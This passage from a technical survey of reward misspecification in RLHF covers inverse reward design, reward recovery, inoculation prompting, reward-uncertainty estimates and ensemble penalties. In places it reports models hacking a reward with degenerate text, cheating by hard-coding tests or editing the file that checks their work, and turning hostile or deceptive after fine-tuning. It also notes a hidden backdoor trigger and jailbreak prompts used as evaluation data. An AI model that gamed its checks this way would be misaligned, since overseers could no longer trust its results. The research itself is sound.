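| Answer | Quality only | Quality and length | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, quality 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 500 words, quality 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The reward model picks the padded answer, 5 to 1. Maximizing the average over the two candidates also picks it if they are equally probable. Worst-case optimization picks the short answer. The choice of zero point could reverse the decision in the lava example, but it does no harm here if the developer uses an answer from her collection as the zero point, because both candidates give that answer the same score.

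All this depends on how she tested the reward model. Suppose she had trained a policy on it, seen the policy give the padded answer to this question, and kept the reward model when the only alternative was a reward for quality. With $\beta=1$ in the designer model, she would keep it 27% of the time if she cared only about quality and 82% of the time if she valued both quality and length. Starting from even odds, the probability that she values length rises to 75%, whereas in the first case the same reward model was not evidence about length.

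### Obstacles of cost and of principle

The most obvious obstacle is that every proxy in the denominator needs its own training run, although the answers from one run can be reused for every candidate true reward. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, report that one RLHF run of GPT-2 medium, which has only 345 million parameters, took 56 hours. At that rate, a hundred proxies would take nearly eight months.

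The obstacle is the compute needed for many training runs, and there are ways to reduce it. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective reweights the reference policy's answers, so one large pool of answers sampled from that policy could approximate the results of those runs. The approximation would be least accurate for the most important proxy rewards, whose highest-scoring answers are too strange to appear in the pool.

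Defining the space of possible rewards is hard in principle. Lavaland had a few types of terrain, but nobody has a short list of the properties that make an answer good. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes building such a list by hand, starting with length and progressively adding other interpretable features, and training policies on the resulting proxies. It counts an attempt as successful only if a "ground truth" reward rises steadily along with the proxy. The paper calls this reverse reward engineering, but it uses a known target reward to look for a proxy, which is the opposite of inverse reward design.

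A developer could use the numbers inside a neural network as features instead. If those features don't capture what she wants, the posterior will settle on a wrong reward however much computing power she has. If they capture thousands of properties that her tests never varied, almost any unfamiliar answer will get a very low score from some plausible candidate reward, so worst-case optimization will rule out almost all unfamiliar answers. The set of alternative proxies is just as open-ended, because a developer who wrote one rubric could have written countless others, and the posterior depends on which of them the method includes.

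The length example shows that the inference depends on the test context, meaning which answers the developer saw, and developers seldom publish that. Keeping a log would take little effort, but it would not help with a reward whose history is already lost. In the case of the GPT-4o update, a method given only the fact of the release would take it as some evidence that OpenAI found the flattery acceptable. To avoid that mistake, the method would also need information about how little OpenAI's benchmarks and user trials could reveal about flattery.

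### Recovering a reward from a trained model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second approximation, which applies inverse reinforcement learning to the machine's own behaviour, suggests an approach that needs less computation. Two papers, mostly by the same group at Imperial College London, report a similar calculation for language models, but their purpose is to find out what a finished model was trained to do.

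In the earlier paper, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used RLHF to make two small models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then set the classifier aside and tried to recover it from the models' answers. They paired non-toxic answers from the trained model with toxic ones from the model before RLHF, and fitted a linear layer on the network's internal features to score the non-toxic answers higher. Their loss doubled the penalty when a toxic answer scored higher.

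The recovered reward classified 84.15% of test sentences correctly for the 70-million-parameter model and 88.52% for the 410-million-parameter model. Half the sentences were toxic, so guessing would have scored 50%. But these figures measure how well the recovered reward detects toxicity, which is not quite the same as how closely it matches the original reward. Joselowitz and colleagues report slightly higher accuracy for the recovered rewards than for the classifier they were meant to reproduce.

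They also used the recovered rewards to train new models. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of toxic output was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after RLHF with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. The larger model is a weaker test because neither reward changed it much. Its probability fell from 23.7% to 22.2% with the original reward and 22.3% with the recovered one. When the original RLHF had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model did no better than chance.

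The experiment also showed the ambiguity central to inverse reward design. Each of 60 fitting passes produced a different reward model, and eight of these models classified toxicity about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some mainly penalized toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that a practitioner could choose among such rewards or combine them in an ensemble.

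Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, kept the whole distribution of rewards. They used six models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, again trained against a toxicity classifier. For each prompt they took a 20-word-fragment continuation $o^+$ from the trained model and another, $o^-$, from the original model. They assumed that the first was preferable under the unknown reward, whose weights $\theta$ apply to the network's internal features $\phi$:

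$$P(\theta\mid\text{pairs})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_i \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(o_i^+)-\phi(o_i^-)]\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a prior on the weights and a fixed scale $\alpha$. Bou and colleagues approximated the posterior with independent normal distributions and updated it over five rounds of data. It narrowed each time, but a posterior of this form does so almost automatically as data accumulate, even if no linear reward is right.

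Their reinforcement learning runs are better evidence. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter model on the average reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the averages from later rounds, its answers stayed coherent and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier. Bou and colleagues avoided reward hacking by collecting more data before training. They always optimized the average and discarded the uncertainty, so they did not make the policy cautious.

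They also propose using the uncertainty to flag answers whose inferred reward is unreliable. The variance of an answer's reward correlated almost perfectly with its distance from the training data ($r=0.989$). Much of this correlation follows from the mathematics, because with a linear reward and independent weights, the variance is $\sum_j \sigma_j^2\phi_j^2$, where $\sigma_j$ is the uncertainty of weight $j$. This sum is itself a kind of distance from the average answer.

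Neither paper infers what the designers of the toxicity classifier wanted. If the classifier had wrongly penalized every mention of a religion, a perfect audit would recover that penalty with no indication that it was a mistake. Inverse reward design would at least take into account whether the designers had tested the classifier on sentences about religion. Bou and colleagues cite *Inverse Reward Design* among methods that typically return a single, overconfident reward, although its method returns a posterior over rewards.

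Krishna and Sahoo's "inverse alignment problem" is further from Berkeley's ideas about reward uncertainty than its name suggests. They pause RLHF, hold the policy fixed, and fine-tune the reward model on up to 2,000 existing comparisons that resemble the policy's current answers. After two rounds, with another language model as judge, the four versions of their method won 53 to 59% of the time against a policy whose reward model had used 2,000 comparisons, and 41 to 55% against one whose reward model had used 75,000. The method makes the proxy reward more accurate for the policy's current answers, but it assumes that the comparisons express what people want.

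### Inferring a reward from an instruction

An instruction is closer to a written reward than a model's answers are, because a person chooses the words for a situation. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied this choice of words with people booking flights. A customer who picks a flight from a list by asking for "the JetBlue flight" could also have called it the expensive flight. Her wording suggests that she cares about the airline, but leaves it uncertain how she feels about high fares. Inverse reward design relies on the same reasoning, and Anca Dragan worked on both papers.

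The model assumes that an utterance $u$ serves two purposes, identifying the right flight in the current list $M$ and describing the customer's reward $\theta$ more generally:

$$P(u\mid\theta,M)=\alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u\mid\theta,M)+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u\mid\theta)$$

Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over $\theta$, which the program updates after each request. Lin and colleagues represented what else a customer could have said with a fixed set of short utterances from their training data. A small language model estimated how well each one fitted a flight or a reward. This made the denominator practical to compute because scoring an utterance needs no planning or training run.

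They collected 2,568 utterances from pairs of online workers. One worker in each pair received a reward with eight features, such as price and airline, and the other had to book flights. With $\alpha=0.5$, the inferred reward picked the best of three new flights 59.1% of the time. Using only the flights that people referred to gave 52.8%, and using only their descriptions gave 57.8%. Guessing would give 33%, and knowing three of the eight features perfectly would give 60.2%. Combining the two sources added only 1.3 points to the accuracy from descriptions alone.

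Of these methods, Lin and colleagues' comes closest to inferring a reward from a proxy. It treats words chosen for one set of options as evidence about other options, and it compares those words with other things the speaker could have said. But the words are a request, not a reward used to train a policy. The setting is also much simpler than a chatbot's, with eight known features. Lin and colleagues chose flights using the average of the posterior, so they did not test caution.

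### Changing the prompt to fit the reward

Since 2025, researchers have also used inoculation prompting to change what a model learns from a flawed training signal. They leave the signal alone and rewrite the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on programming answers that cheated by hard-coding the result of the visible test. They added an instruction to write code that works only on that test, and removed it after training. The resulting model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also did better than the original model, even though all its training answers cheated.

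Another of their experiments resembles the length example. They trained a model to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. With the best wording, telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions that named the wrong property, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. By analogy, a developer who suspects a bias towards length could ask for long answers during training, but Wichers and colleagues did not test that.

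Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the technique at the same time in *Inoculation Prompting*, and their explanation resembles inference about intent. Models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes become hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this effect. Tan and colleagues hypothesize that the model would otherwise infer malign intent from the bad code, and that the prompt works by "explaining away" that intent. They also found that inoculation makes the training examples less surprising to the model, which should reduce the pressure to change its general behaviour.

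This resembles the reasoning about Alice, who left out a penalty for lava because her training map had none. An inoculation prompt similarly accounts for a bad answer, so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way in general. This comparison is an interpretation, and Wichers and colleagues do not cite inverse reward design. An important difference is that the robot can work out for itself which features the training map left untested, whereas inoculation usually requires developers to know the flaw and describe it. Inoculation also doesn't produce a set of alternative rewards that the model could take into account to act cautiously.

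The description can be vague. Tan and colleagues blocked a hidden trigger for bad behaviour by mentioning "an unusual token" in the prompt without identifying it. But the wording matters in ways that are hard to predict. In a test on flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". They recommend choosing prompts that strongly elicit the bad behaviour before training. The strength of elicitation correlated with success at between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. This measure failed in a fifth setting, where the original model did not follow the instructions. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to comply with requests for bad behaviour.

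Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They describe simultaneous work by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, called recontextualization, that extended the idea to reinforcement learning by varying the prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives the wording of a prompt for a reinforcement learning run. The prompt lists known ways to cheat and says that cheating is helpful here because one purpose of the training is to find weaknesses in the tests. Developers who use such a prompt tell the model directly that a high score on these tests is not what they want elsewhere, whereas inverse reward design would have the model infer this.

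How well the separation lasts is uncertain. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned an arithmetic task in which they could cheat by editing the file that checked their work. They cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt and almost never after it was removed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), however, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt and still found misaligned behaviour under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. Tests on ordinary prompts may therefore miss situations in which the bad behaviour returns.

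*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closer to inverse reward design by labelling the kind of evaluation behind each piece of feedback. Inoculation separates flawed feedback from ordinary behaviour, whereas these labels are meant to help the model learn how behaviour under weak evaluation relates to what stronger evaluation would favour. In inverse reward design, the robot similarly receives information about which map its reward was written for, although this parallel is also an interpretation. The evidence for evaluation labels so far is two deliberately small proof-of-concept experiments.

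## What uncertainty in a language reward model measures

A cautious system needs an estimate of how uncertain its reward is. In inverse reward design, that estimate comes from a posterior over what the designer meant. Language model researchers usually take it from the reward model instead. Some measure how much scores differ between several reward models trained on the same data, some measure how much annotators disagree, and some look at how close two answers' scores are. All of these are called reward uncertainty, but each can be high when the others are low.

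### Four cases

In the length example, five reward models trained on the developer's comparisons could all learn to reward length, and would then all score the padded answer well above the short one. The annotators also agreed with one another, but it would still be unclear what the developer wants.

Suppose a user asks for a poem in Welsh, and the training data contain almost no Welsh. The developer clearly wants the better of two poems, and any Welsh speaker would pick the first. Five reward models score it higher by 1, 2, 4, 6 and 12 points. The average lead of 5 points is large, but the spread shows that the data barely constrain the score. Training on a few hundred comparisons between Welsh poems would bring the five models' scores closer together.

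Annotators can be deeply divided between two answers even when a reward model scores them far apart. Suppose half the annotators rank a crude joke above every other answer, and the other half rank it last. Most of the other answers are dull, and a mild pun beats each dull one 95% of the time. A reward model has to give each answer a single number. The crude joke wins half its comparisons with the dull answers, so it scores about the same as they do, and the pun scores about 2.9 points more. The reward model therefore predicts that 95% of annotators will prefer the pun to the crude joke, but they actually split evenly. Given enough data, every reward model will learn these scores. The developer may also be certain that she wants family-friendly jokes.

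The last case is two answers that make the same points in a different order. Everyone thinks they are equally good, every reward model gives them nearly the same score, and the developer doesn't mind which one the user gets. Annotators who have to choose will pick at random, so the predicted probability is 50%, the most uncertain value possible. A method that measures uncertainty by the margin would flag this harmless pair and miss the padded answer.

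### Ensembles of fine-tuned language models

Adam Gleave, a Berkeley PhD student, tested the disagreement between reward models during an internship at DeepMind. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) hoped to use this disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label and to make reinforcement learning risk-averse. The second aim is close to the Berkeley idea of caution, but they took the ensemble method from earlier machine learning research and did not cite inverse reward design.

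Their data were human judgements about which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. Each member of the ensemble began as a copy of the same 417-million-parameter language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher. The members differed in the random starting weights of a new final layer and in their training data. Each trained on its own random half of the comparisons, counted twice, which is a form of bootstrapping. Training adjusted the whole network.

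Gleave and Irving first tried active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label. They hid the labels of 92,858 comparisons and let the program reveal 4,096 of them. At each step it drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that looked most informative. One version chose the comparison whose predicted outcome was closest to 50%. Another chose the one on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most, and a third followed the preferences of a randomly picked member. None did significantly better than choosing at random. A rule similar to the second had helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks that Paul Christiano and colleagues tested in 2017.

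The failure may have come from bad uncertainty estimates, a bad rule for using them, or comparisons that were all about equally informative. To find out which, Gleave and Irving replaced the annotators with an "oracle", a reward model trained on the full dataset. They sampled labels from the oracle's predicted probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data. The oracle's probabilities gave them the exact aleatoric uncertainty of every comparison, so they could measure each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

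A good measure of epistemic uncertainty would be largest where the error was largest. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared). Larger models did modestly better, and bootstrapping made no significant difference.

The same reward models were well calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives one answer a 70% chance, annotators choose that answer about 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly. If a model gave 60% on every comparison and was right 60% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities couldn't be used to tell which predictions were wrong. Calibration concerns total uncertainty, most of which in this dataset may come from the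 annotators. Gleave and Irving suspect that aleatoric uncertainty was often large enough to obscure the epistemic part. That would explain why choosing comparisons near 50% didn't help, since this method would tend to select comparisons whose labels are nearly random.

Gleave and Irving also suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. A reward model can learn from a few thousand comparisons only because it stays close to the pretrained model, so members that share a pretrained model also stay close to each other. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, but they didn't test this, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

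Small ensembles also estimate variance imprecisely. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a variance estimated from $K$ members has a relative error of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$ if the rewards follow a normal distribution. The error is 71% for five members. It is only 22% for 42 members, so sampling noise can't be the main reason the correlation reached only 0.36.

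### Disagreement between annotators

The crude joke is an example of hidden context, the term *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context can include the annotator's identity or the instructions she received. Siththaranjan and Laidlaw were at Berkeley, where Hadfield-Menell had earlier worked on inverse reward design.

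They imagine a chatbot for college applicants that asks users whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read something else. Suppose the information annoys 80% of users, which counts as −1 point each, and is worth 20 points to each of the rest. Its average value is 3.2 points, but users prefer something else in 80% of the comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

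Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary preference learning amounts to a voting rule. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of annotators who prefer answer $a$ to answer $c$, and $\hat r$ the fitted reward. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving out regularization, every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $a$ if it is compared once with every other answer, and the right side is the number it actually gets. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by total wins, which is the voting method called a Borda count. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

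Their proof contains an example with three answers. The first has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. The second has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest. The third has a value of 2 for everyone.

| Answer | Average value | Beats first | Beats second | Beats third | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Second | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 1.3 |
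| Third | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.5 |

The first answer has the highest average value, and most annotators prefer it to each of the others. The second gets the top score because annotators prefer it to the third so often. Solving the equation gives about 1.17 for the second answer and 1.03 for the first, with the third at 0. The reward model therefore predicts that 54% of annotators prefer the second to the first, but only 40% do.

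No method of fitting the comparisons can always recover the average of the annotators' values. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half. The second answer is better on average. If it were worth 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse on average. Annotators would split evenly in both cases, so the data would be identical. But the ranking is generally correct if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer.

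Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of rewards instead of a single number. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s=1$ for both answers, a lead of 2 points means a 92% chance of winning. If $s_a$ is 5, the same lead gives 65%. Training can learn the spread because an answer's record against many opponents reveals it. The crude joke wins about half the time against both the pun and the dull answers. No single score can produce that record, but a very wide distribution can. A second version of the method spreads probability over ten evenly spaced reward values.

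### The jailbreak experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in one part of the dataset and the more harmless answer in another. A reward model trained on both parts does not receive the instruction that produced each label. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each part alone and on both together.

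They then collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful answer higher. The cautious versions score an answer by the 1% quantile of its reward distribution, the value that its reward has a 1% chance of falling below.

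| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious version scored the harmful answer higher in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary reward model, and lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. The gain came entirely from using the low quantile. With mean scores, the distributional models scored the harmful answer higher in more pairs than the ordinary model did. A harmful answer often had a high mean, because it was helpful, and a wide spread, because annotators judged it differently under the two sets of instructions.

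The method also measures how much hidden context a dataset contains. Its statistic $r^2$ is the share of the variation in reward that the answers account for. For the mean-and-spread models it was 0.89 on the helpful data and 0.77 on the harmless data, but only 0.53 on both together, with nothing in the models' input to indicate that the data mixed two objectives.

However, Siththaranjan and colleagues had made the hidden context stronger than it was in the original data. Harmful requests had mostly appeared in the harmless part of that data, so the prompt could indicate which objective applied. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite objective. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators 63% of the time when it labelled by the original objective. The researchers also did not train a chatbot, so the rates describe which answers the reward models preferred,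 not what a trained policy would say.

Siththaranjan and colleagues state that distributional preference learning does not try to measure uncertainty from a lack of data. The spread of scores for the crude joke would stay wide even with unlimited comparisons, because annotators would still disagree about it. The network also outputs a mean and a spread for a Welsh poem unlike anything in the training data, but both are extrapolations. Nothing in the training forces that spread to be wide, so the method could give an unfamiliar answer a wrong score with a narrow spread.

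Caution about this kind of uncertainty means avoiding answers that some people dislike. This works well for harmful instructions but also excludes useful information about Pell Grants. With the numbers above, the 1% quantile of the reward for including the grant information is −1, and leaving it out scores 0, so the cautious rule leaves it out. A robot avoiding lava is uncertain about a single true reward, whereas here each annotator's reward may be clear and the question is whose should count.

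### How researchers now compute uncertainty

Training several complete reward models is expensive, so many researchers keep one language model and vary only a small part of it. They use the resulting uncertainty estimates to choose which comparisons to label and to penalize answers whose reward is uncertain during training. *RewardUQ* (2026), by a group at ETH Zurich, surveys the methods and compares four of them.

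The simplest of these puts several small networks, called heads, on top of a frozen language model. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which each head computes a reward. The average over the heads is the reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. The ETH group used 20 heads and added a penalty that kept each head near its random starting weights, so that the heads stayed different. Another penalty kept the rewards centred on zero. Without it, two heads could rank every pair of answers the same way but score every answer 10 points apart, which would register as high uncertainty.

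An ensemble varies more of the network when each member has its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights added to the layers of a language model. The ETH group trained eight adapters. They also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, and measured how much the reward changed across 20 random patterns. Their dropout model was a policy trained directly on comparisons, and its reward was based on how much more likely it made an answer than the reference policy did.

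The Bayesian last layer needs no ensemble. It keeps the embedding $z$ fixed and assumes that the reward is $\theta^\top z$, with a normal prior on the weights $\theta$. The uncertainty of an answer's reward is then approximately

$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_i (z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected answer in comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. Suppose the embedding has two features, correctness and tone, and the data are 100 comparisons in which the answers differ by one unit of correctness and not at all in tone. With $\lambda=1$, one unit of correctness adds an uncertainty of 0.1. One unit of tone still adds 1, the same as before there were any data, and Alice's lava weight kept its prior for the same reason. Of the current methods, this one is mathematically closest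 to inverse reward design, though its evidence is comparisons and not a developer's choice of reward.

Some researchers also measure uncertainty with heads that output a mean and a variance, as in distributional preference learning, or simply with the margin between two scores. The ETH group describes both approaches but tested neither. Its own methods assume that each answer has one fixed reward and that all variation between annotators is random noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption, any uncertainty left in the reward is epistemic. Mean-and-variance heads assume that the reward itself varies, so a variance of 4 can mean too little data in one model and divided annotators in another.

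### Comparing the methods

The ETH group gave every answer an interval, its reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. A useful method is confident when it is right and unconfident when it is wrong, which the group combined into one score:

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}$$

$T$ and $F$ are the numbers of true and false predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are how many of each were confident. If a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and 4 of its 20 mistakes are confident, it scores 0.37.

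The group also measured calibration in two ways. The first sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies. The second does the same for the ends of the interval, but counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bound. An interval wide enough to cover everything would pass the second test, but it would score zero on the measure above because no prediction would be confident.

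The group built its reward models from either general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It used the adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required. The group trained the methods on three datasets of roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

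*RewardUQ* found that no method did best in every setting, and that model size and the starting model mattered most. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the separate heads beat it on the smallest dataset. Both methods depend on a frozen embedding, and both improved greatly when it came from a Skywork reward model. When it came from a general language model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the network itself. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, their confident correct predictions increased faster than their confident mistakes declined.

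The methods differed little in calibration. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was typically below 0.10 for all of them. Part of the remaining error may come from the labels. Hahami and colleagues note that a comparison gets the same label in the training data whether 51% or 99% of people would agree on it. They recommend recording annotators' confidence.

These results don't settle Gleave and Irving's conjecture about similar ensemble members. The best configurations shared even more of the network than Gleave and Irving's ensembles did, which seems to be evidence against the conjecture. But the ETH group's score also rises with accuracy, and a better starting model improves accuracy whether or not it improves the uncertainty estimates. The group also didn't train policies against these reward models, so the comparison leaves out the unusual answers that optimization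 produces.

### Errors that all the data share

Gleave and Irving recall an earlier project in which Daniel Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries, and the model they trained learned to copy the first sentences of each article. Ziegler and colleagues blamed time pressure. Copied sentences are accurate, and hurried annotators preferred them because checking for copying was a fast way to judge accuracy.

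None of the methods above would have flagged the problem. Every member of an ensemble trains on labels from the same hurried annotators, so all the members would score copying highly. A mean-and-variance head would estimate little disagreement, because the annotators shared the habit, and the margins would be large. Calibration tests on held-out comparisons would look fine too, because the held-out labels contain the same preference.

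In the Bayesian last layer, $H$ multiplies each difference between two embeddings by itself, so swapping the preferred and rejected answers leaves $H$ unchanged. If annotators had chosen the worse answer in every comparison, the reward model would rank everything backwards with exactly the same uncertainty. The calculation also takes the existing reward model's embedding as given, so any bias from Skywork's 26 million pairs does not increase the uncertainty.

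Newer methods with statistical guarantees have the same limit. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to output intervals, then widen or narrow the intervals until they contain the recorded reward in a chosen share of held-out examples, such as 90%. The guarantee covers new answers only if they resemble the held-out ones, which come from the same distribution as the training data. Pan and colleagues observe that a policy moves away from that distribution as it trains. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the reward annotators recorded, which would be too high for a copied summary.

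Detecting such an error requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as a second set of judgements from annotators with more time. A Bayesian method could also model how hurried people choose, much as inverse reward design models how designers write rewards, but the researchers would have to suspect the habit first.

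## Lowering the reward where reward models disagree

A measure of uncertainty protects a policy only if it changes the reward that training maximizes. The usual way to do this with an ensemble of reward models is to combine their scores into a single reward that is lower where they disagree. In 2023, researchers found that this reduced overoptimization in small language models but did little about errors that all the reward models shared. Later work has reduced the computing resources the method needs and derived its main rules from one formula.

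### Three rules and five reward models

Coste and colleagues compare three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that $k$ reward models give an answer:

$$\mu=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \mu-\lambda\sigma^2 \ \text{ with }\ \sigma^2=\frac1k\sum_i(R_i-\mu)^2$$

They call these mean optimization, worst-case optimization and uncertainty-weighted optimization. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of variance lowers the reward. Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same question, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

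| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.998 |
| Y | 3.0, 3.2, 3.1, 2.9, 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.89 |
| Z | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.998 |

If the policy can choose only between X and Y, maximizing the mean reward leads it to Y, and both cautious rules lead it to X. X is the right choice if Y exploits an error in four of the reward models, and the wrong one if the fifth model is mistaken. Under worst-case optimization, a low score from any one model can rule out a response. Under the variance penalty, the choice depends on $\lambda$. Y's variance is 1.22 and X's is 0.004, so the policy still chooses Y if $\lambda$ is below about 0.41.

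Now suppose Z is a bad answer, padded with repetition, and all five reward models have learned to give padding high scores. Every rule selects Z, because its scores are high and their variance is as low as X's. No other formula applied to these five scores could show that they are all too high.

The cautious planner in Lavaland also used the lowest of several candidate rewards, but its candidates came from a posterior. That posterior included rewards with a heavy lava penalty because nothing in the training map ruled them out. Each member of an ensemble is instead a best fit to the comparisons, so the ensemble may leave out other rewards that are compatible with them. In the padding example, a reward that penalized padding might fit the data equally well, but none of the five training runs produced it.

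### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in 2023 on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences served as the gold reward model and labelled the comparisons. In the main experiments, each ensemble had five proxy reward models of 44 million parameters each. All five trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of their output layer and the order in which they saw the comparisons. Some ensembles trained on the gold model's original labels. For others, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

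The best-of-n sampling experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles' final gold scores exceeded the single reward models' average by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The shape of the curves is better evidence. With noisy labels, the mean rule's gold score eventually declined, but neither cautious rule's did.

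Their reinforcement learning runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF, which improves the policy in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, they needed a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times as high, which significantly reduced the final score. The ensemble therefore let the policy move much more freely where the reward models agreed.

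The researchers also tracked the ensemble's variance during training. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting value under the mean rule, but rose by only about 20% under a variance penalty with $\lambda=0.1$. This supports the proposed mechanism, in which a policy trained on the average drifts towards answers that the members disagree on, and suggests that a fairly small penalty mostly stops the drift.

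Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member added little. The cautious rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. But the experiment suited ensembles in one respect, because its labels were flipped at random and so favoured no particular kind of answer. Hurried annotators who reward copying all bias the reward model in the same direction.

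### Putting the scores on a common scale

Taking the lowest of five reward models' scores makes sense only if their scales share a zero point, and preference training leaves that point arbitrary. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the zero point can even vary from prompt to prompt, because training only compares answers to the same prompt.

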